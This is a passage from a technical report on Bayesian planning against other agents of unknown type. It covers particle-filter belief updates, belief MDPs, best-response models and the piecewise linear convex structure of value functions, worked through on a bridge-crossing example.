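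A planner that knows the observation probabilities can avoid the waste by keeping every particle and weighting it, as *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) does. The planner moves each particle forward with the simulator, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the real observation given the simulated state and actions. If the planner can see the others' action, it uses the real $a'$ in every particle and multiplies the weight by $\pi_\theta(a' \mid h')$.

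Suppose the planner at the bridge has 1,000 particles, half of them courteous. After a yield, each courteous particle has weight 0.9 and each pushy one 0.1, so the courteous particles hold 90% of the total weight, which is the correct share. But the filter is now less efficient, because 500 particles carry little weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights after scaling them to add to 1. Here it has dropped from 1,000 to about 610. When it gets too low, the planner *resamples*: it draws 1,000 particles with probability proportional to weight and makes the weights equal again. About 900 of the new particles are courteous.

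This cycle is still standard. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) resamples when the weight is concentrated on too few particles, while *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) resamples after every observation. Galesloot and colleagues combined weighted particles with a method that estimates values for small groups of agents, and scaled from 10 agents to 64 on a firefighting problem. In the same tests, adding weights alone also improved Silver and Veness's planner.

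Resampling has a serious drawback when part of each particle never changes, as is the case with the agent's type. Suppose the planner has 100 particles, 50 of each type, and resamples once after seeing two yields. Each draw is pushy with probability 1/82, so about 29% of the time no pushy particle survives. The filter then gives probability 1 to the agent being courteous, however many refusals follow, because there is no pushy particle left to gain weight. The exact belief that the agent is courteous would fall from 0.988 to 0.1 after three refusals. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) reports the same failure when the fixed quantity is the structure of the environment. The particles converged on a single structure, which contradicted the true posterior and led to poor performance.

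Running out of suitable particles is called *particle deprivation*, and the remedy, *reinvigoration*, adds fresh ones. Silver and Veness suggest adding artificial noise to existing particles. For types, that means occasionally switching a particle to another type, which brings back lost types but distorts the belief.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* uses a slower and more principled procedure called Gibbs sampling. Applied to types, it alternates between two draws. Given a type, it samples a sequence of hidden events that fits everything the planner has seen. Given that sequence, it samples a type in proportion to the type's prior times the probability that type gave to the whole sequence of actions. Because the second draw goes back to the prior, a type that the filter lost can return. When the list of types is short, a simpler fix is to keep a separate set of particles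 for each type, so that resampling never eliminates a type.

Another option is to run extra simulations until enough matching particles turn up. Schwartz and Kurniawati did this in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, but they allowed at most 1,000 rejections per update and then accepted particles without checking them. The planner's beliefs generally became more accurate as the number of simulations rose from 10, but in some environments they got worse at 1,000 simulations. The researchers think the rejection limit is the likely cause, because a larger filter reaches it more often. In the later study by Schwartz and colleagues, the filter had 100 particles for each second of planning time, up to 2,000, and accuracy improved more or less steadily with planning time. They expect longer lists of policies to need more particles,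 though the increase should be smaller if many of the policies behave alike.

If the other agent is also a planner with beliefs, each particle must contain those beliefs. The filter in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* samples at every level of nesting.

### Softening or sharpening the update

Giving each type a small probability of acting at random keeps one unexpected move from permanently ruling it out. Suppose each type follows its plan with probability 0.95 and otherwise picks one of five moves at random. Its planned move then has probability 0.96, and each other move has probability 0.01. One unexpected move divides a type's odds against another type that had planned that move by 96, and one later move that only the first type planned restores them.

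The size of the random component is a compromise. If the type acted at random half the time, the factor would be only 6, so a single slip would distort the belief only a little, but the planner would learn more slowly. Whatever the size, the update is still exact Bayesian reasoning, applied to slightly different candidates.

The same can't be said of a *temperature*. Zhu and Lin include a parameter $\beta$ and raise the product of likelihood and old belief to the power $1/\beta$:

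$$b^+(\theta) \propto \big(\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, b(\theta)\big)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. With $\beta = 0.5$, the update squares the odds that Bayes' rule would give at every step. One yield on the bridge then moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.988, as if the planner had seen two. Worse, the update also squares the old odds, so a planner at 0.9 that sees an action equally likely under both types moves to 0.988 when it should stay at 0.9.

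Values above 1 do the reverse. With $\beta = 2$ the planner takes the square root of the odds at every step, which gradually discounts old evidence. Even if the agent yields forever, the belief approaches but never exceeds 0.9. This could be useful against an agent that might change its behaviour, but the planner would never become sure of an agent whose behaviour stays the same.

Zhu and Lin keep $\beta = 1$ in all but one of their planners. In the exception, $\beta$ drops from 1 towards 0 when a nearby agent has stood still for long enough, which puts the whole belief on the most likely type. The planner then treats the agent as an obstacle and drives around it. This relies on agents in their test problem stopping for good once they reach their goals. Whenever $\beta$ differs from 1, the belief is not the probability of each type given the evidence, and the guarantees for Bayesian updating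 do not apply.

### When the belief finds the true type

With two types like those on the bridge, the belief converges quickly. If the agent is courteous, each observed action multiplies the odds that it is courteous by a geometric average of about 5.8. With the 80% sensor, the factor is about 1.65, so the planner needs roughly 3.5 times as many observations to reach the same confidence.

Multiplying action probabilities assumes that an agent's type never changes. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, call the resulting belief the *product posterior* and show how it fails when the type does change. Suppose a coin toss before every step decides whether an agent follows "always A" or "always B". Once the planner has seen both actions, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so the posterior is zero divided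 by zero.

Their alternative, the *sum posterior*, adds the action probabilities over time instead of multiplying them. In the coin-toss example it correctly converges to one half for each type. But it can be wrong when the product posterior is right. If an agent always plays A, and the candidates are "always A" and "A or B with equal probability", the sum posterior settles at 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. On the bridge, against an agent that is always courteous, it would settle at 0.82 for the courteous type, and the planner would keep predicting a yield with probability 0.76 instead of the true 0.9.

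Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum posterior finds the true distribution of types if two averages go to zero over time. One measures how often different types would take the same action, and the other measures how randomly the types act. They argue that neither condition is unreasonable, because learning agents explore less over time and a designer should avoid near-duplicate types anyway to save computation. The assumption that agents act less randomly over time may suit learning programs, but human drivers don't become deterministic with practice. If the designer can estimate how often agents switch types, it is better to include switching in the Bayesian update. With a 5% chance of switching at each step, a belief of 0.9 after a yield becomes $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$ for the next step.

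The guarantee described earlier, that predictions eventually become accurate when types are fixed, applies to the product posterior. For any fractional tolerance, there is a time after which the probability the planner gives to each entire continuation of play is within that tolerance of the true probability. Even then, the planner may not know the type.

A paper by Crandall, Albrecht and colleagues gives an example with two actions, C and D. The other agent plays C as long as the planner played C in the previous round. After the planner plays D, the agent switches to D forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. A planner that always plays C sees the same behaviour from both types, so its belief stays at the prior. If it plays D once and the agent switches immediately, the belief in the 0.5 type rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and stops there, because both types now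 play D with certainty. The planner predicts every later move correctly but never learns which type it faces.

The same thing can happen whenever two types give identical probabilities to every action along the path the players take. Schwartz and Kurniawati may have seen a case of it. They tested a planner in four environments, and in three of them its belief in the true type rose as the episode went on. In the fourth, a game of collecting food on a grid, the planner never learned the type, yet it predicted the other agent's actions about as well as in the other environments. They suggest that the four hand-written policies in that game were practically indistinguishable.

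They also report that, on average, the planner did not fully identify the type in any environment, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the inference and not to their filter. But the filter may have contributed, because they say the rejection limit probably made the beliefs less accurate in some environments. Comparing the filter with exact updates on a problem small enough to allow them would separate the two explanations.

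As with the driver who always takes the detour, not knowing the type matters only when the planner considers leaving its usual path. A planner that has always played C still estimates the risk of playing D from the designer's prior alone.

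## Building the decision process over states and beliefs

The planner can update its beliefs after each step with Bayes' rule, but to choose actions it needs a decision problem whose state includes the belief. It can then compare an action's immediate reward with the information the action will reveal. The construction first turns the game into a POMDP with the other agents' types in the hidden state, then turns the POMDP into an MDP.

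### From the game to a POMDP

The designer starts from the rules of the game, the list of types with their policies $\pi_\theta$, and the prior. Suppose for now that everyone sees the state and each other's actions, and that each type reacts only to the current state. The POMDP then has these parts:

- The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$.
- The actions are the planner's own.
- Action $a$ leads from $(s, \theta)$ to $(s^+, \theta)$ with probability $T_{\pi_\theta}(s^+ \mid s, a)$, the averaged transition probability from the known-policy MDP. The type stays the same.
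- The reward is $R_{\pi_\theta}(s, a)$, an average of the same kind.
- After each step, the planner observes the new state $s^+$ and the others' joint action $a'$.

The observation should include the other agents' actions as well as the state. Zhu and Lin define it as the state alone, although their belief update also uses those actions. This makes little difference on their grid maps, because an agent's new position nearly always reveals its move. But on the bridge, if the planner waits, the state moves to the second step whatever the other agent does, so a planner that observed only the state would learn nothing from that step about how the other agent acts.

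The POMDP has more states than the game. Zhu and Lin's 8 × 8 map with two agents has 930 game states and 30 types, so the POMDP has 27,900 states. But the planner can see $s$, so its belief only has to cover the 30 types.

### The belief MDP

The *belief MDP* is an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs $(s, b)$. In state $s$ with belief $b$, the planner expects the others to take joint action $a'$ with probability

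$$P(a' \mid s, b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \pi_\theta(a' \mid s).$$

Write $b^{a'}$ for the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the planner sees $a'$ in state $s$. If the planner takes action $a$, then with probability $P(a' \mid s, b)\, T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')$ the others take $a'$ and the process moves to $(s^+, b^{a'})$. The expected reward is $\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b)\, R(s, a, a')$. The optimal value function therefore satisfies

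$$V(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b) \Big[ R(s, a, a') + \gamma \sum_{s^+} T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, V(s^+, b^{a'}) \Big].$$

Each possible action of the others leads to its own next belief, so $b^{a'}$ must stay inside the sum over $a'$. Zhu and Lin's printed transition formula sums the probabilities of all the others' actions before attaching a next belief. Taken literally, it would give two different next beliefs on the bridge a probability of 1 each. The expectation form of their Bellman equation is correct because it pairs each joint action with the belief that follows from it.

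On the bridge, crossing at the second step earns $16p - 8$ on average and the detour earns 2, so $V(2, p) = \max(16p - 8,\ 2)$. Now suppose the planner is at the first step with even odds. Crossing is worth 0 and the detour is worth 2. If it waits, it pays 1 and sees a yield or a refusal with equal probability. A yield takes it to $(2, 0.9)$, which is worth 6.4, and a refusal takes it to $(2, 0.1)$, which is worth 2. Waiting is therefore worth

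$$-1 + 0.5 \times 6.4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.2.$$

The best plan is to wait, then cross if the other agent yields and take the detour if it refuses. Waiting is a *probing action*, valuable partly because of what it reveals about the other agent. The designer didn't have to add a bonus for exploring. Albrecht and colleagues point out that exploration is implicit in this kind of calculation, because the planner predicts how each action will affect its own beliefs.

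An optimal policy of the belief MDP is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected return under the prior, including the value of learning. It may not be the best policy if the prior is inaccurate. For example, waiting first is optimal for a planner that starts from even odds, but if nearly all the agents on this bridge are pushy, taking the detour at once is better.

### The fixed-belief MDP

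Zhu and Lin also define a "belief-induced MDP", which is a different and smaller object. It averages the others' behaviour under the present belief and then assumes that the belief never changes. To avoid confusion, call it the *fixed-belief MDP*. Its value function satisfies

$$V_b(s) = \max_a \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b) \Big[ R(s, a, a') + \gamma \sum_{s^+} T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, V_b(s^+) \Big].$$

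The equations differ only in the last term, where the belief MDP updates the belief to $b^{a'}$ and the fixed-belief MDP keeps $b$ constant. The fixed-belief MDP has only as many states as the game, so a standard solver can handle it if the game is small enough. The belief MDP has a continuum of states, because $p$ can be any number between 0 and 1.

A planner that solves the fixed-belief MDP acts as if the other agents drew a new type from $b$ at every step. On the bridge with even odds, it treats the other agent as the coin-flipping driver from earlier, whose past behaviour doesn't predict its future behaviour. It calculates that after waiting it would still have even odds and would take the detour, for a total of $-1 + 2 = 1$. It therefore takes the detour at once and earns 2, 1.2 less than the Bayes-optimal plan earns.

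The belief that the fixed-belief MDP uses is not wrong on average. The next belief will be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the average of these is 0.5, the present belief. This is true in general when types are fixed, since

$$\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b)\, b^{a'}(\theta) = \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, b(\theta) = b(\theta).$$

The fixed-belief MDP replaces the possible next beliefs with their average. But the planner benefits from the differences between those beliefs, because it can cross if the belief is 0.9 and take the detour if it is 0.1. The two MDPs give the same answer when there is nothing useful to learn, for example when only one type has positive probability or only one decision remains. Zhu and Lin attribute the suboptimal plans to the neglect of future learning. A planner can reduce the loss by updating $b$ and solving the fixed-belief MDP again after every step, which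 is a form of replanning during play.

### When the agents see different things

In a partially observable stochastic game, the hidden state is the triple $(s, \theta, h')$ from the previous section, where $h'$ stands for the others' private histories. Suppose the planner takes action $a$. The probability that the others take $a'$, the world moves to $s^+$, the planner observes $o$ and the others observe $o'$ is

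$$D(s^+, \theta, h'a'o',\, o \mid s, \theta, h', a) = \pi_\theta(a' \mid h')\, T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, Z(o, o' \mid s^+, a, a').$$

Summing this over everything the planner doesn't see, weighted by the belief, gives the probability $P(o \mid b, a)$ of each observation. The expected reward is

$$R(b, a) = \sum_{s, \theta, h'} b(s, \theta, h') \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid h')\, R(s, a, a'),$$

and the Bellman equation becomes

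$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b, a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after taking $a$ and observing $o$. The state $s$ no longer has a place of its own because the planner may not see it. If the observation does include $s^+$ and $a'$, the belief puts all its weight on the true state, the others' histories hold nothing that the planner hasn't seen, and the equation reduces to the one for $V(s, b)$.

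The planner now has one next belief for each observation it can make, so if two actions of the others produce the same observation, the planner has the same belief after either. Suppose the planner on the bridge watches the other agent through the sensor that is right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, a reading of "yield" gives a belief of 0.74, and crossing is then worth 3.84. A reading of "refusal" gives 0.26, so the planner takes the detour and gets 2. Waiting is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 3.84 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.92$, slightly less than the 2 it would get from taking the detour immediately, so waiting for information is no longer worthwhile with this sensor.

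Garrido-Merchán warns that a POSG has no finite sufficient summary in general, because one agent needs beliefs about the other's history, the other's beliefs about the first agent's history matter in turn, and so on indefinitely. The construction here avoids this regress because a type is a function from histories to action probabilities. The other agent's type and history therefore determine its action probabilities, whatever it believes about the planner. Schwartz and colleagues draw the same contrast with interactive POMDPs, a more general framework in which the planner represents the others' beliefs explicitly. The drawback of using histories is that the set of them keeps growing.

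### Why the belief is a sufficient summary

The planner's history contains more information than its belief. To show that the planner can safely discard the extra information, let $h$ be the planner's own history, $x = (s, \theta, h')$ the hidden triple, and $b_h$ the belief about $x$ after $h$.

The function $D$ above gives the probability of the next triple and the next observation from $x$ and $a$ alone, with no mention of $h$. Two facts follow:

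1. The expected reward and the probability of each observation are averages over $b_h$, so they depend on $h$ only through $b_h$.
2. The next belief is $b_{hao}(x^+) = \sum_x b_h(x)\, D(x^+, o \mid x, a) \,/\, P(o \mid b_h, a)$, so it depends only on $b_h$, $a$ and $o$.

The planner's own policy doesn't appear in either because the planner chooses $a$ using only $h$, so given $h$, the choice provides no further information about $x$.

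Let $W_n(h)$ be the highest expected return the planner can get in $n$ more steps after history $h$. With no steps left, $W_0(h) = 0$ for every history. With $n$ steps left,

$$W_n(h) = \max_a \Big[ R(b_h, a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b_h, a)\, W_{n-1}(hao) \Big].$$

If $W_{n-1}$ depends only on the belief, then by the two facts so does everything on the right, and so does $W_n$. By induction, this is true for every $n$. If rewards are bounded and $\gamma < 1$, $W_n$ converges to the infinite-horizon value, which therefore also depends only on the belief. Garrido-Merchán traces this theorem for POMDPs to Åström in 1965.

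On a longer version of the bridge, for example, "yield, refusal" and "refusal, yield" both lead to a belief of 0.5, so a planner that waited throughout can treat the two sequences alike if the same number of steps remain. If the types' behavior depended on the order of events, the belief would contain different histories $h'$ after each sequence, and the planner would correctly distinguish the two sequences.

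The proof assumes that $b$ is the true conditional probability. If the planner uses the sum posterior, or sets Zhu and Lin's temperature to any value other than 1, the first fact fails because the probabilities in the Bellman equation no longer match the planner's model of the world.

### What the construction assumes

The planner must know the rules of the game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy assume that it knows everything except the types and how they are assigned. If the planner is wrong about $T$ while the state and actions are visible, its plans get worse but its belief about the types is unaffected, because $T$ cancels from the update. In a POSG, the update depends on $T$ and $Z$, so errors in either also distort its belief about the types. For example, a planner that doesn't know the road is icy will mistake drivers who brake too late for pushy ones. If the rules are uncertain, the designer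 can include the unknown part in the hidden state.

The other agents' policies must also be fixed functions of what they have seen and done. An agent that learns by a fixed rule meets this condition. Suppose an agent meets the planner at the bridge every day and yields with probability $(1 + c)/(2 + n)$, where $c$ is the number of the past $n$ days on which the planner tried to cross. After three attempts in four days, it yields with probability 0.67. This rule can be a type, but the decision process must then cover all the days together, because trying to cross today makes the agent more likely to yield tomorrow.

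Oliehoek and Amato, in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, note that any adaptive algorithm can be modeled as long as the planner has enough computing power to track the algorithm's internal states. A learner may also explore at random, because $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities over actions. But the learning rule has to be among the candidates. Otherwise, the planner will try to explain the agent's behavior with types that don't adapt in that way.

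The construction also allows types that switch at random, if the transition from $(s, \theta)$ includes the switching probability. The proof still works because the next triple depends only on the current one.

The belief MDP can't represent an agent whose behaviour depends on the planner's policy itself, and not only on the planner's past actions. Suppose the agent at the bridge has a copy of the planner's program, and always yields if the program would cross at the second step after seeing a refusal at the first, but otherwise never yields. A planner that solves the belief MDP from even odds waits first and doesn't cross after a refusal, since crossing at a belief of 0.1 would lose 6.4 on average. The agent therefore refuses, and the planner waits, takes the detour and earns 1. A program that would cross after a refusal could cross at the first step and earn 10, because the agent would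 yield. Solving the Bellman equation misses this plan because it finds the best action in each state separately, and here the reward depends on what the planner would do in a state that it never reaches.

If two companies train their driving software against each other, each final policy depends on the other company's policy, even if nobody steals a program. Garrido-Merchán warns that the reduction to a single-agent problem fails under this kind of simultaneous learning. Once both companies stop training, either program can be a type for the other. An agent that only guesses the planner's policy can also be a type, because its guess doesn't depend on what that policy actually is.

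Finally, the true policies should be among the candidates, or at least close to one. Oliehoek and Amato bound the cost of a small error. Suppose there is one other agent, and its true policy and the assumed one never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any action. Over an unlimited horizon, the value of any plan then differs between the two by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, |A'|\, \gamma\, \|R\|_\infty}{(1 - \gamma)^2},$$

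where $|A'|$ is the number of actions the other agent has and $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The bound is loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 10, it is 90, when no plan can be worth more than 100. It becomes useful only for very small errors: at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it is 1.8.

### Poker, best-response models and the Harsanyi-Bellman method

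*Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) applies the construction to a simple poker game with an eight-card deck, against an opponent whose policy the planner knows. A gambler and a dealer each put one coin in the pot and receive one card. The gambler can then bet a second coin, and if the gambler doesn't, the dealer can. A player who faces a bet either matches it or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

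The hidden part of the state is the opponent's card. The planner's belief starts uniform over the other seven cards. When the opponent bets, the belief shifts towards the cards the opponent's policy bets with. Only a few beliefs can occur in such a short game. Each player has 16 possible decision points, one for each card in each of two betting situations, so the belief MDP is finite and standard methods solve it exactly.

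Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method against an opponent playing the game's equilibrium. The best response earned 0.0625 coins per game as the dealer and lost 0.0625 as the gambler, the same as the equilibrium policies. This confirms that the construction works, but the test couldn't have shown a gain over equilibrium play, because no policy does better against an equilibrium opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. They wanted best responses because equilibrium policies don't exploit weak opponents, but the experiment did not include a weak opponent.

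Oliehoek and Amato's 2014 paper generalises the idea to what they call a *best-response model*. Each other agent has an internal state, a policy that maps the internal state to action probabilities, and a rule for updating the internal state after each action and observation. The hidden state of the planner's POMDP consists of $s$ and the other agents' internal states. If each internal state is the agent's full history, this is the POSG construction above with a single type. If each internal state is a memory state of a finite-state controller, the POMDP is finite.

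They then drop the assumption that the planner knows the policies. They add a table of counts to the hidden state instead of listing candidate types. The table records how often each combination of hidden state and planner's action led to each next hidden state and observation. The planner can't see the hidden states, so it can't see the counts either, and it keeps a belief over the possible count tables. The counts describe the combined effect of the world and the other agents, so the planner doesn't need to separate the two. In the earlier example, it could learn that cars stop late at this junction without working out whether the ice or the drivers are the cause. However, there are infinitely many possible count tables, and the planner learns slowly.

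In experiments on a problem where two agents listen at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, the planner got close to the best possible value within 250 episodes of three steps each, even when it didn't know the other agent's policy. In a second problem, where it had to meet another agent on a 2 × 2 grid, it improved but was still well short of the optimum after 250 episodes.

The *Harsanyi-Bellman* method, which dates from 2013, combines Harsanyi's types with the Bellman equation and is the version closest to this report's notation. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a planner that looks ahead through possible futures and weights each type by its posterior probability, which it computes from the actual history only. The types respond to imagined events in the lookahead, so the planner can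 foresee that tit-for-tat will punish a defection, but it doesn't update its belief on those events. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2014 analysis also keeps the belief fixed during the lookahead.

The later version by Albrecht and colleagues computes the posterior from the imagined history instead. This changes only one symbol in the formula, but it lets the belief update as the planner looks ahead. In the bridge example with even odds, the earlier method takes the detour and earns 2, while the later one waits and earns 3.2 on average.

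Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argued that the earlier method is optimal if the true types are among the candidates, because the planner eventually learns them. But the planner may never learn the types, as in the example with actions C and D, and the bridge encounter ends long before the planner would have learned them.

The earlier method still did well in practice. In one test, three players on a 10 × 10 grid collected food, some of which needed several players to lift. The planner had four hand-written types, and although none exactly matched its partners, it earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms. It earned more than three times as much when it used a version of the sum posterior that gives more weight to recent evidence. It completed 83% of its tasks, against about 75% for the best of the learning algorithms. Six people who played the same games completed all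 of them, and outscored even a version of the planner that knew the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people being much better at planning ahead, which suggests that limited search, as well as imperfect types, held the planner back.

The method was also tested on 427 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012, who played 20 rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, the planner won more often than both the visitors and a competing algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led people to cooperate, which raised the players' combined payoff.

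### A hidden state that never changes

In an ordinary POMDP any part of the hidden state can change, but here the type stays fixed for the whole interaction. The planner faces one of several MDPs with the same states and actions, and it doesn't know which. Researchers have studied this special case under many names. Zhu and Lin call it a contextual MDP with an unobserved context, and Garrido-Merchán calls it a latent MDP. van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, study multi-environment MDPs and list hidden-model MDPs as close relatives.

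Garrido-Merchán observes that Harsanyi's treatment of unknown types and the Bayesian treatment of an unknown environment are the same construction when there is only one decision-maker. His example has two slot machines and three pulls. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, with all values equally likely. Always pulling the known machine earns 1.5 on average. The best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.67 on average, because the player can stay with it if the first pull pays and switch to the known machine if it doesn't. The unknown machine corresponds to the unknown agent on the bridge, and the first pull is a probing action.

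Some questions are easier for multi-environment MDPs because an environment stays ruled out once an observation rules it out. In a general POMDP, a state that was ruled out can become possible again, as when an object is moved into a room that was empty a minute ago. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this property to study whether a single policy can reach a target with certainty in every environment. For general POMDPs, this question is EXPTIME-complete, so the time any algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For multi-environment MDPs, they prove that it is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can answer it using polynomial memory. With two environments, it takes only polynomial time. But writing down the winning policy can still take exponential memory, because the right action may depend on which environments the planner has already ruled out, and the number of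 such sets doubles with each added environment.

This helps most when types are deterministic, or at least when some types never take certain actions. On the bridge, both types sometimes yield and sometimes refuse, so the planner never rules out either one and its belief can move in both directions. The same happens if the designer gives every type a small probability of acting at random. The prior also matters for expected return, but not for reaching a target with certainty.

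## Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

The belief MDP has infinitely many states, so a planner can't compute a separate value for each one. It doesn't need to when the number of steps is limited, because the value function is then the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines. Such a function is called *piecewise linear and convex* because its graph consists of straight pieces whose slope never decreases from left to right.

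### A fixed plan has a straight-line value

A *conditional plan* specifies what the planner does now and what it will do later after everything it might observe. An example is "wait, then cross if the other agent yields and take the detour if it refuses". Against any one type, a conditional plan has a fixed expected return. The list of these returns, one for each type, is the plan's *alpha vector*, written $\alpha(\theta)$. If the planner doesn't know the type, the plan's expected return is the average

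$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \alpha(\theta).$$

This is linear in the belief, because the entries of the vector stay the same and the belief only supplies the weights.

With one step left on the bridge, crossing has the alpha vector $(8, -8)$, where the first entry is for the courteous type. This vector gives the line $8p - 8(1-p) = 16p - 8$. The detour's vector, $(2, 2)$, gives a flat line at 2. Waiting has the vector $(-1, -1)$ and is never best. The maximum of these lines is the value function from the previous section, $V(2, p) = \max(2,\ 16p - 8)$, which has a corner at $p = 0.625$.

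Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the general argument. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many conditional plans, and the value of each is linear in the belief. The planner can pick the best plan for its belief, so the value function is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore piecewise linear and convex.

The value function is convex because a planner with more information can choose its plan more precisely. At a belief halfway between two others, the best plan's expected reward is the average of its expected rewards at those two beliefs. At each of the two, the planner could use that same plan or a better one, so the average of their values is at least as high as the value at the midpoint.

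### Two steps on the bridge

At the first step, crossing and taking the detour end the encounter, so each is a complete plan. If the planner waits, it sees either a yield or a refusal and then has three possible actions, which makes nine more plans and eleven in total. To find the vector for "wait, then cross after a yield and take the detour after a refusal", the planner averages over what each type would do:

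- against a courteous agent, $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2 = 6.4$;
- against a pushy agent, $-1 + 0.1 \times (-8) + 0.9 \times 2 = 0$.

Only three of the eleven plans are ever best.

| Plan at the first step | Against courteous | Against pushy | Value at belief $p$ | Best when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 2 | 2 | $2$ | below 0.3125 |
| Wait, then cross after a yield or take the detour after a refusal | 6.4 | 0 | $6.4p$ | from 0.3125 to 5/6 |
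| Cross | 8 | −8 | $16p - 8$ | above 5/6 |

The value function with two steps left is therefore

$$V(1, p) = \max(2,\ 6.4p,\ 16p - 8).$$

For each of the other eight plans, one of these three does better against both types. For example, waiting and then crossing regardless of what happens earns 7 and −9, 1 less in each case than crossing immediately.

The vectors show that waiting is worth 1.6 less than crossing at once if the agent is courteous and 8 more if it is pushy. The detour is worth the same against both types, so it is the safest choice for a planner that doesn't trust its prior.

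Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the planner can use its belief once to choose a plan and then follow the plan without updating the belief. A planner that starts from even odds only has to remember "cross if it yields, otherwise take the detour", because the calculation of the breakpoints already used Bayes' rule.

With more than two types, the regions where each plan is best are flat-sided shapes instead of intervals. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states this for cost-minimisation problems, where the value function is concave instead of convex.

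### The induction proof

The general theorem comes from Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, who illustrated it with a machine-maintenance problem. Their proof works for any hidden state, including another agent's type. In the notation of the belief MDP, the claim is that for every visible state $s$ and every number $n$ of remaining steps, there is a finite set of vectors $\Gamma_n(s)$ such that

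$$V_n(s, b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_n(s)} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \alpha(\theta).$$

With no steps left, the value is zero, so $\Gamma_0(s)$ contains only the vector of zeros. Now suppose the claim is true for $n-1$ steps. The Bellman equation for $n$ steps is

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b) \Big[ R(s, a, a') + \gamma \sum_{s^+} T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, V_{n-1}(s^+, b^{a'}) \Big].$$

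The difficult part is the next belief, $b^{a'}(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, b(\theta) / P(a' \mid s, b)$, which is not linear in $b$ because $b$ also appears in the denominator. But the denominator is the probability of seeing $a'$, and the Bellman equation multiplies by that same probability. The two cancel:

$$P(a' \mid s, b)\, V_{n-1}(s^+, b^{a'}) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_{n-1}(s^+)} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \alpha(\theta).$$

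The right-hand side is a maximum of finitely many linear functions of $b$. If $P(a' \mid s, b)$ is zero, the planner never sees $a'$, and we take both sides to be zero.

The planner can choose a different vector for each pair of $a'$ and $s^+$ that it might see. Call this choice $\alpha_{a', s^+}$. Each combination of an action $a$ and a full set of such choices gives one new vector:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s) \Big[ R(s, a, a') + \gamma \sum_{s^+} T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, \alpha_{a', s^+}(\theta) \Big].$$

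This is the expected return against type $\theta$ of taking $a$ now and then following the plan chosen for each outcome. There are finitely many combinations, so $\Gamma_n(s)$ is finite, and $V_n(s, b)$ is the maximum over it. This completes the induction.

The bridge shows the cancellation in numbers. After a yield, the belief is $0.9p/(0.1 + 0.8p)$, which is a curve in $p$, and so is the value of crossing at that belief. But the probability of a yield is $0.1 + 0.8p$. Multiplying the two gives

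$$(0.1 + 0.8p)\left(16 \times \frac{0.9p}{0.1 + 0.8p} - 8\right) = 14.4p - 0.8 - 6.4p = 8p - 0.8,$$

which is a straight line. Adding the cost of waiting, −1, and the detour after a refusal, $2(0.9 - 0.8p)$, gives $6.4p$ as before.

The same proof works for a planner that observes the world through sensors. The probability that cancels is then $P(o \mid b, a)$, and each vector has one entry for every combination of state, type and private history. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) carry out the induction for a planner that sees the other agent's actions but only partly observes the state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* extends the theorem to agents that hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.

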